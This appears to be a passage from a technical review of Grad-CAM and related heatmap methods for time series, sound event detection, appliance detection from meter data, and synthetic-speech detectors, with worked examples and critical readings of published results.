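The paper rates XCM's explanations as perfectly faithful because, in earlier tests, Grad-CAM's maps changed when researchers randomised the model or its training data. Those tests can detect a map that doesn't depend on what the model learned, but they can't establish that every highlighted reading contributed to the decision.

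As a classifier, XCM had the best average rank of 11 methods on 30 benchmark datasets, although its lead over the next two wasn't statistically significant. XCM also used four days of body temperature and activity data to detect when dairy cows were fertile. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alerts and missed cases, was 69.7%, compared with 55.3% for a commercial system. The heatmap for one correct alert highlighted unusually high activity on the final day, a known sign of fertility.

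*Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (2025) uses XCM to extract maps from time series because XCM's maps are easy to compute. Neither the XCM paper nor the dCAM paper compares the two methods, so it is unclear how well XCM's sensor map would handle a class that depends on timing between sensors.

### Heart and motion recordings

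SignalGrad-CAM, a software package from Pe and colleagues, applies Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to existing one- and two-dimensional networks. One example is a two-dimensional network used to detect signs of a heart attack in 12-lead electrocardiograms. Its heatmap had the same values for every lead, which the researchers attribute to the structure of the network's filters. Using a two-dimensional network therefore doesn't guarantee a separate explanation for each sensor.

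Another example uses recordings from Kinect cameras, which track three coordinates for each of 25 body joints. For a thumbs-up gesture, the heatmaps of the two-dimensional networks highlighted the fingers, but also unrelated parts such as the left knee and the head. Pe and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use spurious features. The heatmap alone can't confirm that, because averaging the gradients can also highlight joints that the model ignores. Holding the knee coordinates constant and running the model again would help show whether it uses them.

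Data from the knee may also be useful to a model. Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* that the signals in this field are strongly correlated and only indirectly related to the activity. For example, the knee's position could indicate where the person is standing, which helps to interpret the hand's position.

For the two purely convolutional networks, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave almost identical maps. The maps differed more for two networks with LSTM layers, which process the time steps in order and can therefore produce different gradients at different times. On a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the formulas guarantee that Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and plain CAM agree, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the highlighted joints mattered.

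The package is meant to explain the logit, but some models output only probabilities. For these, the package uses the logarithm of the probability, on the assumption that it differs from the logit only by a constant. That assumption fails with softmax, so the heatmap has the shape of the probability map instead of the logit map.

### Classes defined by frequency, amplitude or trend

All these methods assign importance to points in time. This suits classes that differ in a local shape, such as a pulse, but many signals differ in a property of the whole series. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a dominant frequency, which is hard to show on a time axis in a way users can understand.

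The peak filter with weights −1, 2, −1 illustrates the problem. Compared with the first series in the table, the second has larger peaks and the third has fewer.

| Series | Feature map | Mean | Normalised heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3 | 0, 6, 0, 6, 0, 6, 0, 6 | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |

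A classifier could separate all three series by the mean of the feature map. The heatmaps correctly mark the peaks but do not show whether the height or the number of peaks decided the class. The first two heatmaps are identical, even though one series has three times the amplitude of the other. A steady upward trend causes a similar difficulty, because every part of the series contributes to it.

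*What about the Latent Space?* (2023) studied this problem in ten experiments on simulated series. It calls such properties latent features because they aren't directly visible as values in the series. In four experiments, the class depended on a local shape lasting a fifth of the series. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase (how far a wave is shifted in time) or amplitude of sine waves. The researchers trained six classifiers, two of which appear in the table.

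| Class depends on | Experiments | Accuracy, convolutional network | Accuracy, LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local shape | 4 | 62.2% | 93.1% |
| Frequency | 2 | 96.1% | 93.8% |
| Phase | 2 | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Amplitude | 2 | 99.8% | 100% |

The convolutional network learned the latent features much better than the local shapes, but the explanation methods failed to produce interpretable maps when the class depended on a latent feature. High accuracy therefore doesn't mean that a heatmap over time will be informative.

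The study tested Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, Kernel SHAP and an attention mechanism, but not CAM or Grad-CAM, so its results are only indirect evidence about Grad-CAM. But the same difficulty is likely to affect Grad-CAM, because on a one-dimensional network it also outputs one importance value per time step.

The problem matters in practice because researchers commonly assume that the information in many medical signals, such as brain recordings, lies in their frequencies, according to *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance*, the workshop paper that preceded the study.

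*What about the Latent Space?* suggests two remedies when heatmaps are hard to interpret. One is to compute the suspected features first, such as frequency with a spectrogram, and explain the classifier in terms of them. The other is a counterfactual explanation, which shows a similar series from the other class next to the original. In the study's examples, these comparisons made differences in amplitude and phase visible.

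### Benchmarks with known answers

*Don't get me wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared nine explanation methods for time series on six real datasets, using five measures of quality, and none consistently outperformed the others. Real datasets rarely indicate which time points should matter, so researchers often build artificial datasets where this is known.

In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) describe Grad-CAM as poor at locating important time points, and propose a new classifier instead of a new way to explain existing ones. They used four synthetic datasets along with real audio, sleep and machine data. TimeSliver divides the series into overlapping segments and describes each by learned features and by how often the readings fall into certain ranges of values. It multiplies the two descriptions, adds up the results over all segments and passes the total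 to a linear layer.

TimeSliver can split the score by segment, much as CAM splits a logit by cell. On one synthetic dataset, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.94, about 10% better than the next best method. However, it replaces the classifier, so it can't be used to explain a model already in use.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software for testing heatmaps on time series with known patterns. It adds a class-specific pattern to a background signal, records the pattern's position and scores heatmaps against it. A low score can mean that the heatmap is wrong or that the classifier used only part of the pattern, such as the edge of a pulse. Each pattern occupies a limited window of time, so the scores measure how well a method finds local shapes, not how well it explains a class that depends on the frequency of the whole series.

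## Turning a heatmap into salient segments

To replay the part of a recording that supported a label, an analyst needs a start time and an end time. Software gets these from a heatmap by marking salient segments, the unbroken stretches in which the heatmap exceeds a threshold. The times also depend on several choices unrelated to the network, which move the start of a segment by almost 90 milliseconds in the four-cell example below.

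### The procedure

The input is a Grad-CAM map for one class, and the output is a list of times.

1. Reduce the map to one value per time step. One-dimensional filters already give a curve, but a spectrogram map needs an average or a maximum over its frequency rows. Suppose a whistle has the value 1 in one of ten rows and 0 in the others, while a hiss has 0.2 in all ten. The maximum ranks the whistle higher (1 against 0.2), and the average ranks the hiss higher (0.2 against 0.1).
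2. Stretch the curve to the frame rate. Repeating each cell's value keeps the edges of the cells. Linear interpolation draws ramps between cell centres, which changes where the curve crosses the threshold.
3. Normalise the values, usually by dividing by the largest.
4. Mark every frame at or above the threshold. A higher threshold gives shorter segments and fewer of them.
5. Join neighbouring marked frames into runs.
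6. Bridge gaps shorter than a chosen length. This keeps a word with a brief silence inside it in one piece, but it adds frames that the heatmap didn't highlight.
7. Drop runs shorter than a chosen length. This removes flicker, along with any real clicks that are just as short.
8. Convert frame numbers to times. With 10-millisecond frames counted from zero, a run from frame 16 to frame 23 covers 160 to 240 milliseconds. Any lag that the stretching introduced needs correcting here.

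The order of steps 6 and 7 can change which segments remain. If two 40-millisecond runs have a 20-millisecond gap between them, bridging the gap first produces one 100-millisecond segment, while dropping everything under 60 milliseconds first removes both runs.

For photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues kept only the largest connected region, which suits pictures of a single object. In a recording, the evidence may be several separate sounds, such as three clicks, so it is safer to keep every segment.

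A median filter can replace steps 6 and 7. It gives each frame the majority mark among its neighbours. *Duration robust weakly supervised sound event detection* (Dinkel, 2020) measured its effect on networks that output a probability for every frame. In one network, a 51-frame filter raised the F1 score for long sounds from 10.2% to 20.2% but lowered it for short sounds from 28.3% to 20.5%. In another, the filter raised the score for long sounds by about as much and barely lowered it for short sounds.

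Dinkel and Yu (2019), in *Duration Robust Weakly Supervised Sound Event Detection*, recommend double thresholding instead of a fixed-length filter. This method keeps a run of values above a low threshold only if the run also exceeds a high threshold somewhere. It can therefore preserve the weaker edges of a long sound while removing isolated weak patches.

If the boundaries of the speech sounds are known, software can also skip the threshold and average the heatmap over each sound.

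### What normalisation hides

Normalisation removes a map's original scale, so values from different recordings can't be compared. Min-max normalisation also moves the lowest value to 0, which can give a nearly flat map a clear peak. For example, it turns (0.50, 0.52, 0.51, 0.50) into (0, 1, 0.5, 0).

Normalisation means that a threshold set as a fraction of the heatmap's maximum always produces a segment unless the map is blank, even for a class to which the model assigns a very low probability. One safeguard is to extract segments only when the class's probability exceeds 0.5. Another is to report the map's maximum before normalisation alongside the segment times.

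Comparing the shapes of normalised maps is still reasonable. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* groups time series using maps that are each scaled from 0 to 1. Such maps can separate series by the location of the evidence but not by its strength.

When the software omits ReLU, negative values can make a segment too long. Min-max normalisation turned the earlier map (−0.375, 0.375, 1, 0) into (0, 0.55, 1, 0.27), so with a 15% threshold the segment would run to the end of the fourth cell, even though that cell's original value was 0.

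*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in photographs, where one very negative spot could brighten the whole map so much that the bounding box covered almost the entire picture. The paper compares four kinds of normalization on CAM maps, using the best threshold for each. The table shows localization accuracy, averaged over three networks.

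| Normalisation | ImageNet | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| Divide by the maximum | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| Min-max, with the 90th percentile as the top | 63.6% | 60.2% |
| Subtract a low percentile, then divide by the maximum | 64.2% | 64.3% |

Very high values can also distort a map. If a click or a padding artefact is five times as bright as everything else, a 50% threshold leaves only that spot. Scaling by a high percentile reduces its influence, and *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) uses the 99th. In a two-second recording with 200 frames, about two frames would be above the 99th percentile. Such a correction doesn't always help, as capping at the 90th percentile lowered accuracy on birds in the table.

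### Choosing a threshold

The map (0, 0.375, 1, 0) from the earlier worked example shows how the rules differ. For this comparison, each cell covers 80 milliseconds, and the software repeats cell values instead of interpolating.

| Rule | Setting | Segment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum | 15% | 80–240 ms | Finds a segment even in a very weak map |
| Share of the maximum | 50% | 160–240 ms | Can miss weaker parts of an event |
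| Fixed value before normalisation | 0.5 | 160–240 ms | Needs a scale that means the same in every recording |
| Top share of frames | Top 50% | 80–240 ms | Sets the total duration in advance |
| Otsu's method | None | 160–240 ms | Splits a map even when it has no clear peak |
| Tuned on labelled data | Varies | Varies | Needs recordings with known event times |

Otsu's method tries every possible cut and picks the one that best separates the two resulting groups. For each cut it computes

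w_0 × w_1 × (μ_0 − μ_1)²

where w_0 and w_1 are the groups' shares of the cells, and μ_0 and μ_1 are their means. Separating the two zeros from 0.375 and 1 gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6875² = 0.118. Separating only the 1 from the rest gives 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.875² = 0.144, so the method marks the third cell alone.

Selvaraju and colleagues set the threshold at 15% of the heatmap's maximum, and the original CAM work used 20%, a value that also appears in masking tests. The best threshold depends on the data. *Auxiliary Tasks Enhanced Dual-affinity Learning for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found 20% best on everyday photographs, because higher thresholds improved precision slightly but cut recall sharply. For radar images, *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) found that 45% worked better than 30%, which included too much background, though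 a single threshold still failed on some images.

The choice of threshold can also decide which explanation method appears best. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues retested five methods that researchers had presented as improvements on CAM. With the best threshold for each, all five averaged between 0.5 and 3.7 percentage points below CAM. They conclude that some of the reported progress had come from thresholds and other tuning.

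A threshold tuned on labelled data can work better than one chosen by Otsu's method. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues report low localization accuracy with Otsu's method. They also warn that tuning the threshold on the test set's labels overstates accuracy, since those labels aren't available in real use. They instead tune it on separate data, using approximate boxes that other software generates.

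But the threshold that best matches labelled events may not be the best one for explaining a classifier. *MetaCAM* (2023) keeps a top share of each map's pixels to find the image regions a model used, and treats this as a different task from locating the object. If a classifier recognises a dog from the first 50 milliseconds of a bark, tuning the threshold on whole barks will lower it until the segments include sound that the classifier didn't need.

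Anyone who mainly wants event times may do better to train a model directly on labelled event times. Choe and colleagues trained a simple network on five fully labelled pictures per bird species, and it scored 85.0%, compared with 70.8% for CAM.

### Scoring a segment

Suppose the true event in the four-cell example lasts from 100 to 240 milliseconds. Three common scores compare it with the marked time:

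precision = overlap / marked time

recall = overlap / true time

IoU = overlap / (marked time + true time − overlap)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when the segment and the event match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. With the 15% threshold, the 160-millisecond segment contains the whole 140-millisecond event, so precision and IoU are both 140/160 = 0.875. With the 50% threshold, the segment lies inside the event but covers only 80 of its 140 milliseconds.

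| Threshold | Interpolation | Segment | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | None | 80–240 ms | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 50% | None | 160–240 ms | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 15% | Linear | 72–268 ms | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 50% | Linear | 136–240 ms | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The lower threshold is clearly better without interpolation, but the higher one is slightly better with it. The best threshold depends on how the software stretches the map, so a threshold from one study may not work with another study's software.

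The F1 score combines precision and recall. For a single recording, it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it is higher than IoU except when both are 0 or both are 1. The two scores are therefore not directly comparable.

### Finding when an appliance ran

The most thorough test of thresholded CAM maps on time series comes from electricity meters. A household meter records only total consumption, and a supplier may want to know when the dishwasher was running. Networks that learn this directly need training data from a sensor on each appliance. Petralia, Boniol and colleagues (2025), in *Few Labels are all you need*, instead trained classifiers to detect whether an appliance had run at any point in a window of 510 readings, and used CAM to find the time. Their method, CamAL, works as follows:

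1. Train 15 convolutional networks, three for each of five filter widths between 5 and 25 readings, and keep the five with the lowest validation error. Each ends in global average pooling and a linear layer.
2. Average the five probabilities. If the result is 0.5 or lower, report the appliance as off for the whole window.
3. Otherwise, compute each network's CAM map, divide it by its maximum and average the five maps.
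4. Multiply the average map by the power reading at each time step and apply a sigmoid. Report the appliance as on wherever the result is at least 0.5.

Grad-CAM would give the same maps on these networks, up to a constant and the ReLU.

As published, the last step would mark every time step where the average map is zero or higher, because a sigmoid reaches 0.5 when its input is zero and power readings are never negative. Multiplying by the power reading would then make no difference. Yet much of CamAL's accuracy came from combining the map with the signal. When Petralia and colleagues left this step out, the map alone produced many false activations, and on one dataset the F1 score fell from 0.34 to 0.17 and precision from 0.51 to 0.16. The software may have shifted the readings first, for example by subtracting their mean, so that low consumption became negative.

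Petralia and colleagues tested CamAL on homes that were absent from the training data, using sensors on the appliances to establish the true times.

| Appliance | Typical power | F1 score in each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | 8,000 W | 0.89 |
| Electric car | 4,000 W | 0.74 |
| Kettle | 2,000 W | 0.70, 0.76 |
| Microwave | 1,000 W | 0.16, 0.13 |
| Dishwasher | 800 W | 0.54, 0.46, 0.32 |
| Washing machine | 500 W | 0.14, 0.04 |

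CamAL worked well for the three appliances that draw the most power and poorly for microwaves and washing machines. Another network trained on the same kind of labels scored worse than CamAL in all 11 cases and scored zero in six of them.

Networks trained with a label for every reading beat CamAL when they had all the available labels. To match it, they needed on average 144 times as many labels but less than a third as many windows, because each window gives them 510 labels and gives CamAL only one. CamAL's advantage is that its labels are cheap. The researchers estimated that sensors cost about $1,000 per household plus $1,500 a year, compared with $10 for a questionnaire.

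In one experiment, CamAL learned only from questionnaire answers about whether each household owned an appliance, with no information about when anyone used it. For electric cars, the results were as good as when it trained with a label for each window.

Accurate classification usually came with accurate timing. The F1 score for timing was generally above 0.7 when balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on windows with and without the appliance) was above 0.9. At lower balanced accuracies, the timing could be good or bad.

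### Finding sound events

Sound event detection has a similar problem, because training clips often have labels such as "dog" or "speech" but no times. The closest equivalents to a Grad-CAM test in this field use CAM. In *A Joint Framework for Audio Tagging and Weakly Supervised Acoustic Event Detection*, Kao, Shi and colleagues trained a pooled two-dimensional network on spectrograms, took the maximum of each class activation map over frequency, and applied a threshold tuned on labelled development data.

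The network was better than earlier systems at recognising which traffic sounds were present, with an F1 score of 66.1% against 60.1% for the best of them, but worse at placing the sounds in time (49.4% against 55.5%). On household sounds, its timing score was 33.0%, slightly above the earlier best of 32.5%. It scored 44.5% on the household development data, which the researchers had used to tune the thresholds and median filters. They suspect that the two sets of household recordings differed, but tuning may also explain part of the gap.

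How well such a system appears to perform can depend on the scoring rule. Bajzik (2021), in *Sound Event Detection System for DCASE 2021 Challenge*, used CAM with a network trained without event times. Under a rule that requires start and end times close to the true ones, its F1 score was 14.1%, compared with 42.1% for the challenge's baseline system. Under a rule based on overlap, it scored 75.2%, close to the baseline's 79.5%. The maps were mostly in the right place but had inaccurate edges. Bajzik considers normalisation the key to better results.

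Dumpis and Virtanen (2026) tested another gradient method, Integrated Gradients, in *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*. They mixed household sounds into ten-second clips, so they knew every event's exact time. They applied the method to a classifier that had learned only which sounds each clip contained, and compared the result with two networks that make a prediction for every frame.

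| Method | IoU in main comparison | IoU at its own best threshold | Peak inside a true event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.39 | 82.6% |
| Frame-by-frame network, clip labels | 0.42 | 0.54 | 97.3% |
| Frame-by-frame network, frame labels | 0.45 | 0.65 | 97.9% |
| Random values | 0.19 | – | 28.3% |
| Loudness | 0.16 | – | 15.9% |

Integrated Gradients clearly did better than chance, and the low score for loudness suggests that it wasn't just marking the loudest moments. Dumpis and Virtanen describe Integrated Gradients' performance as close to that of the frame-by-frame networks. This is true in the main comparison, but the gap is much larger when each network uses its own best threshold.

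The best threshold for Integrated Gradients was the 56th percentile. The more common 80th percentile lowered the IoU to 0.34. If the software applies the threshold to each clip separately, the 56th percentile marks 4.4 seconds of each ten-second clip. A half-second sound could then score at most 0.5/4.4 = 0.11, even if the map's peak were perfectly placed. This may partly explain why a continuous sound like an electric shaver scored 0.67 and dishes scored only 0.20.

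Two further details limit the comparison with Grad-CAM. Dumpis and Virtanen used absolute values, so their segments can include sound that counted against the class, which Grad-CAM's ReLU would remove. They also scored only the sounds the classifier detected, so the IoU of 0.63 for blenders covers only the 15% of blenders it found.

### Why a faithful map can overlap poorly

One part of an event is often enough for a classifier to distinguish its class from the others. Dumpis and Virtanen's classifier recognised speech better than any other class, with an F1 score of 0.95, yet the IoU for speech was only 0.32. They suggest that max pooling contributed to the low IoU. Their network keeps only the highest value that each feature reaches during the clip, so a few distinctive moments can determine the label, and the rest of the speech has little or no effect on the score. A map that covered all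 the speech would then be less faithful to the classifier's decision than one that marked only those moments.

No threshold can separate an event from its background if some of the background is better evidence for the label than part of the event is. Choe and colleagues prove this for photographs. In their example, water may predict the label "duck" better than a duck's feet do, so any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. For audio, suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.95 given the start of a bark, 0.4 given park noise, and 0.3 given the bark's fading tail. Any threshold that includes the tail also includes the park noise, even if the heatmap ranks all three correctly.

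The mismatch is likely to be worse when the classes have a lot in common. Kim and colleagues note that a bird species classifier has to rely on fine details because every picture contains a bird. Similarly, every recording given to a speaker classifier contains speech, so the presence of speech can't help it tell speakers apart.

In the four-cell example, the 50% threshold misses the first 60 milliseconds of the event and gives an IoU of 0.57, whether or not the classifier used the sound in that interval. Replacing that sound tests whether it did. If the class score doesn't change, the map correctly excludes it. If the score falls sharply, the map missed something that the classifier used.

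## What heatmaps show in detectors of synthetic speech

A forger can change the meaning of a recording by replacing a word or two. Such partly fake recordings are useful for studying heatmaps because the researchers who make them know which frames are bona fide, which are spoofed and where the two meet. They can therefore average the heatmap over each type of frame without a threshold.

### Joins between real and fake speech

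Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?*, using PartialSpoof, a dataset in which synthetic or converted speech replaces random stretches of genuine recordings. The software that built the dataset overlaps and blends the two signals where they meet, creating a short transition, or join. Liu and colleagues sorted the frames into joins, bona fide speech, spoofed speech, bona fide non-speech and spoofed non-speech.

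Their measure, relative contribution quantification (RCQ), compares the heatmap's average over one type of frame with its average over all frames:

RCQ_c = 100% × (S_c − S_all) / S_all

Here S_c is the mean heatmap value of all frames of type c in the test set, and S_all is the mean over all frames. If the heatmap averages 0.20 overall and 0.25 at joins, the RCQ for joins is 25%. A value of 0 means that frames of that type are as bright as the overall average.

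The detector passes wav2vec 2.0 features through a one-dimensional convolutional block, a pooling step and a linear layer. The heatmap has one value for every 20 milliseconds of audio. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of the detector on PartialSpoof and another on ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset in which every recording is either entirely bona fide or entirely spoofed. The table shows the RCQ for both copies on partly fake test recordings.

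| Training data | Logit explained | Bona fide speech | Spoofed speech | Joins | Bona fide non-speech | Spoofed non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof | Spoofed | −0.6% | −0.9% | 25.4% | −4.7% | 1.0% |
| PartialSpoof | Bona fide | −8.6% | −4.6% | 58.0% | 10.2% | −1.1% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Spoofed | −3.6% | 25.8% | 21.7% | −33.4% | −7.9% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Bona fide | −7.1% | −27.2% | 37.0% | 38.7% | 15.3% |

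For the copy trained on PartialSpoof, joins were by far the brightest type of frame. This copy also had a lower equal error rate on these recordings (0.73% against 3.60%). Liu and colleagues conclude that concentrating on joins is effective on this dataset.

However, RCQ measures brightness per frame, and joins are short. Within each row of the table, the five values must average to zero when weighted by how common each type of frame is. Solving the four rows together shows that joins make up about 5% of frames. Although the heatmap is clearly brighter at joins, they therefore hold only about 6% of its total for the spoofed logit and 8% for the bona fide logit.

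The high value for the bona fide logit is also puzzling, because after ReLU that map shows only what raised the logit, and a join should lower it. Joins may strongly activate features that contribute to both logits. If so, a map of the difference between the logits would better explain the decision. The paper's formula also multiplies each activation by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, so Grad-CAM's averaged weights might give different values.

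Liu and colleagues also examined the partly fake recordings that the PartialSpoof-trained detector misclassified. For these, the RCQ for joins fell to −10.4%, while bona fide and spoofed speech both rose to about 27%. This fits the idea that the detector needs the joins to recognise a fake. But this is only a correlation, and recordings that such an accurate detector misclassifies may be unusual in other ways. A direct test would be to smooth or remove the joins and run the detector again.

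### A replication, and fakes without clear joins

*WeDefense* (Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues, 2026) repeats the analysis for an open-source toolkit, using the same type of classifier with a different version of wav2vec 2.0. Joins again had the highest RCQ, at 57.5% on the development set and 59.7% on the evaluation set.

They describe their results as consistent with the original, but only the ranking matches. On the evaluation set, the RCQ was 40.5% for bona fide non-speech and 35.6% for spoofed non-speech. In the original, neither was above about 10% for the detector trained on PartialSpoof. The replication also shares two authors and a dataset with the first study. It shows that the preference for joins persists after retraining with another pretrained model, but not that it extends to other kinds of fake.

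A detector that relies on the joins between genuine and fake speech may miss a forgery whose joins are hidden. In *Localizing Speech Deepfakes Beyond Transitions via Segment-Aware Learning*, Mao, Huang and Qian (2026) show a recording where relying on joins appears to cause errors. Their baseline detector, which labels each frame separately, labelled much of the inside of a fake stretch as genuine. Its Grad-CAM map had sharp spikes at the edges of the stretch and almost nothing inside.

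Mao and colleagues changed the training so that the detector also had to predict whether each frame was at the start, middle or end of a stretch, and they spliced training recordings together at random points. Some of the new joins connected two genuine stretches or two fake ones, so a join no longer always marked a change between real and fake. After this training, the heatmap for the same recording stayed bright throughout the fake stretch.

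Reducing the reliance on joins lowered the frame-level error rate on PartialSpoof from 3.95% to 3.32%. On a separate dataset that hides joins with crossfades, the rate fell only from 38.6% to 35.5%, which is still not far below the 50% expected from guessing.

The crossfaded recordings also came from different speech generators, so hidden joins may not be the main reason they are hard to detect. In *PartialEdit*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared edits with and without joins. They usually changed one word per recording with neural speech editors, which leave no joins because they pass the entire recording through a codec (software that compresses and rebuilds sound). For a second version, they cut out the new word and pasted it into the original recording, which created joins.

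| Test recordings | Error rate after training on PartialSpoof | Error rate after training on PartialSpoof and pasted edits |
|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof | 2.55% | 3.00% |
| Seamless edits | 12.95% | 0.64% |
| Pasted edits | 23.72% | 2.61% |

The pasted edits were harder to detect than the seamless ones, so missing joins were not the main difficulty. This is probably because the codec leaves traces throughout a seamless edit, while a pasted edit keeps the original sound everywhere except in the new word. The pasted joins were evidently also too different from those in PartialSpoof to reveal the fakes.

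*PartialEdit* used a different detector from Liu and colleagues and didn't examine heatmaps, so it can't show what that detector relied on. Its results do show that a detector trained on one kind of partial fake can miss another, whether or not the new kind has joins. Training on both kinds largely fixed this for these editors.

### Which speech sounds stand out

Entirely synthetic recordings have no joins between real and fake speech, so interpreting a heatmap requires other landmarks. Taylor and colleagues used phones, which are individual speech sounds as actually pronounced. They transcribed each recording with Whisper and used alignment software to mark where each phone or pause started and ended. They then averaged the detector's two Grad-CAM maps, one for the bona fide logit and one for the spoofed logit, over each phone and pause.

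The detector uses mean pooling and one linear layer, so these maps equal CAM maps up to a constant. Their timing is the main uncertainty, because WavLM mixes information between frames.

The test set contained 680,774 recordings of 737 speakers, of which 138,688 were genuine and 542,086 came from 16 speech-generation systems, known as attacks. The overall equal error rate was 8.52%, but it was above 20% for two of the attacks.

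For each phoneme (the category a phone belongs to, such as /s/), Taylor and colleagues tested whether the heatmap values differed between attacks. They also calculated epsilon-squared, an effect size that estimates how much of the variation in those values the attack explains. On the scale they use, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 is a large one.

| Phoneme | Example | Effect size, spoofed map |
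|---|---|---|
| /oʊ/ | g**o** | 0.135 |
| /ɛ/ | b**e**d | 0.115 |
| /aɪ/ | m**y** | 0.113 |
| /s/ | **s**ee | 0.101 |
| /f/ | **f**ee | 0.098 |

The largest effect size in the bona fide map was 0.113. All 25 phonemes with the highest values in the spoofed map differed significantly between attacks. But even tiny differences are significant in a dataset this large, so the effect sizes are more informative. Even for /oʊ/, the attack explained only 13.5% of the variation.

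These effect sizes measure how much a phoneme's heatmap values change from one attack to another, not how important the phoneme is to the detector. A vowel that supported the "spoofed" label equally strongly for every attack would have an effect size of zero, so the table doesn't show which sounds most often reveal a fake.

A list of the phonemes that best separate the two maps would probably not apply to every speaker. Taylor and colleagues plotted these phonemes for three speakers, and the top ones were different each time. The detector's spoof probability also differed significantly between male and female speakers for 15 of the 16 attacks.

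Non-speech, such as pauses, accounted for between 7% and 25% of the total heatmap, depending on the attack. The highest and lowest shares came from two text-to-speech systems, A20 and A21, which the detector caught about equally well. For A20, non-speech made up about 25% of the heatmap for bona fide speech and 21% for spoofed speech, compared with 7% and 8% for A21.

Interpreting these shares also requires knowing how much of each recording is silent. If pauses fill a quarter of the time, a 25% share means they are no brighter on average than speech. The difference between A20 and A21 might come from longer pauses in A20's recordings rather than from the detector relying more on each moment of silence. RCQ avoids this problem because it compares per-frame averages.

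Peaks in the bona fide map were typically 10–15 milliseconds from the nearest phone boundary, and most lay in the first or last fifth of a phone. Peaks in the spoofed map were typically 37–56 milliseconds from a boundary, well inside the phone. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the detector recognises natural speech by the transitions between sounds and synthetic speech by the steady middle of each sound.

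The 10–15 millisecond figure is more precise than the method allows, since WavLM's frames are 20 milliseconds apart and the alignment software also makes errors, so it can't establish that a peak falls exactly on a boundary. The difference between the two maps is more reliable because it spans one or two frames, but some of it may be due to the length of the sounds. A peak 56 milliseconds from the nearest boundary must be in a phone at least 112 milliseconds long, so the spoofed map may peak more often in long sounds such as vowels.

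### The disagreement over silence

Researchers disagree about whether detectors rely mainly on speech or on the quiet parts around it. In *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction*, Tamiazzo, Milani and colleagues (2026) found that Grad-CAM often highlighted silence and the transitions into and out of it. Grinberg and colleagues found that, for a wav2vec 2.0 detector, Grad-CAM assigned more importance to speech than to non-speech.

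Part of the disagreement comes from terminology. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes work by Sivaraman and colleagues that found distinctive artefacts in unvoiced sounds, especially fricatives such as "s" and stops such as "t". Such sounds are speech made without vibrating the vocal cords. Tamiazzo and colleagues call a frame unvoiced if its energy is at most 5% of the recording's maximum, a definition that includes silence and probably some quiet consonants. Grinberg and colleagues separate speech from non-speech with a voice activity detector, which may classify those consonants as speech.

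Silence is also likely to matter in ASVspoof 2019, which many of these studies use. Its genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the start and end than its fakes, because text-to-speech systems usually produce little silence there. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on only the duration of the opening silence, and it achieved an equal error rate of 15.1%.

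### Removing and adding silence

In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested three detectors on ASVspoof 2019 in several ways. SENet and LCNN take spectral features as input, while AASIST takes the waveform. The table gives the detectors' equal error rates.

| Detector | Original recordings | Silence removed at test time | Retrained and tested without silence | Genuine silence added to fakes |
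|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 1.1% | 25.5% | 20.1% | 23.1% |
| LCNN | 6.8% | 28.7% | 26.4% | 25.4% |
| AASIST | 1.6% | 23.8% | 21.0% | 15.9% |

Removing silence at test time gives the detector unfamiliar input, speech without pauses, which could cause errors by itself. Retraining on such speech avoids this problem but produces a different detector. Its errors show that the silence contained useful information, but not that the original detector used it.

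Adding silence is a more direct test because it leaves the original detector and the fake speech unchanged. Zhang and colleagues took silence from the start and end of genuine recordings and attached it to fakes, which raised SENet's error rate from 1.1% to 23.1%. Trimming the longer recordings to a fixed length might have removed some speech, but this probably explains little of the increase, since adding silence from fake recordings raised the error rate only to 2.7%.

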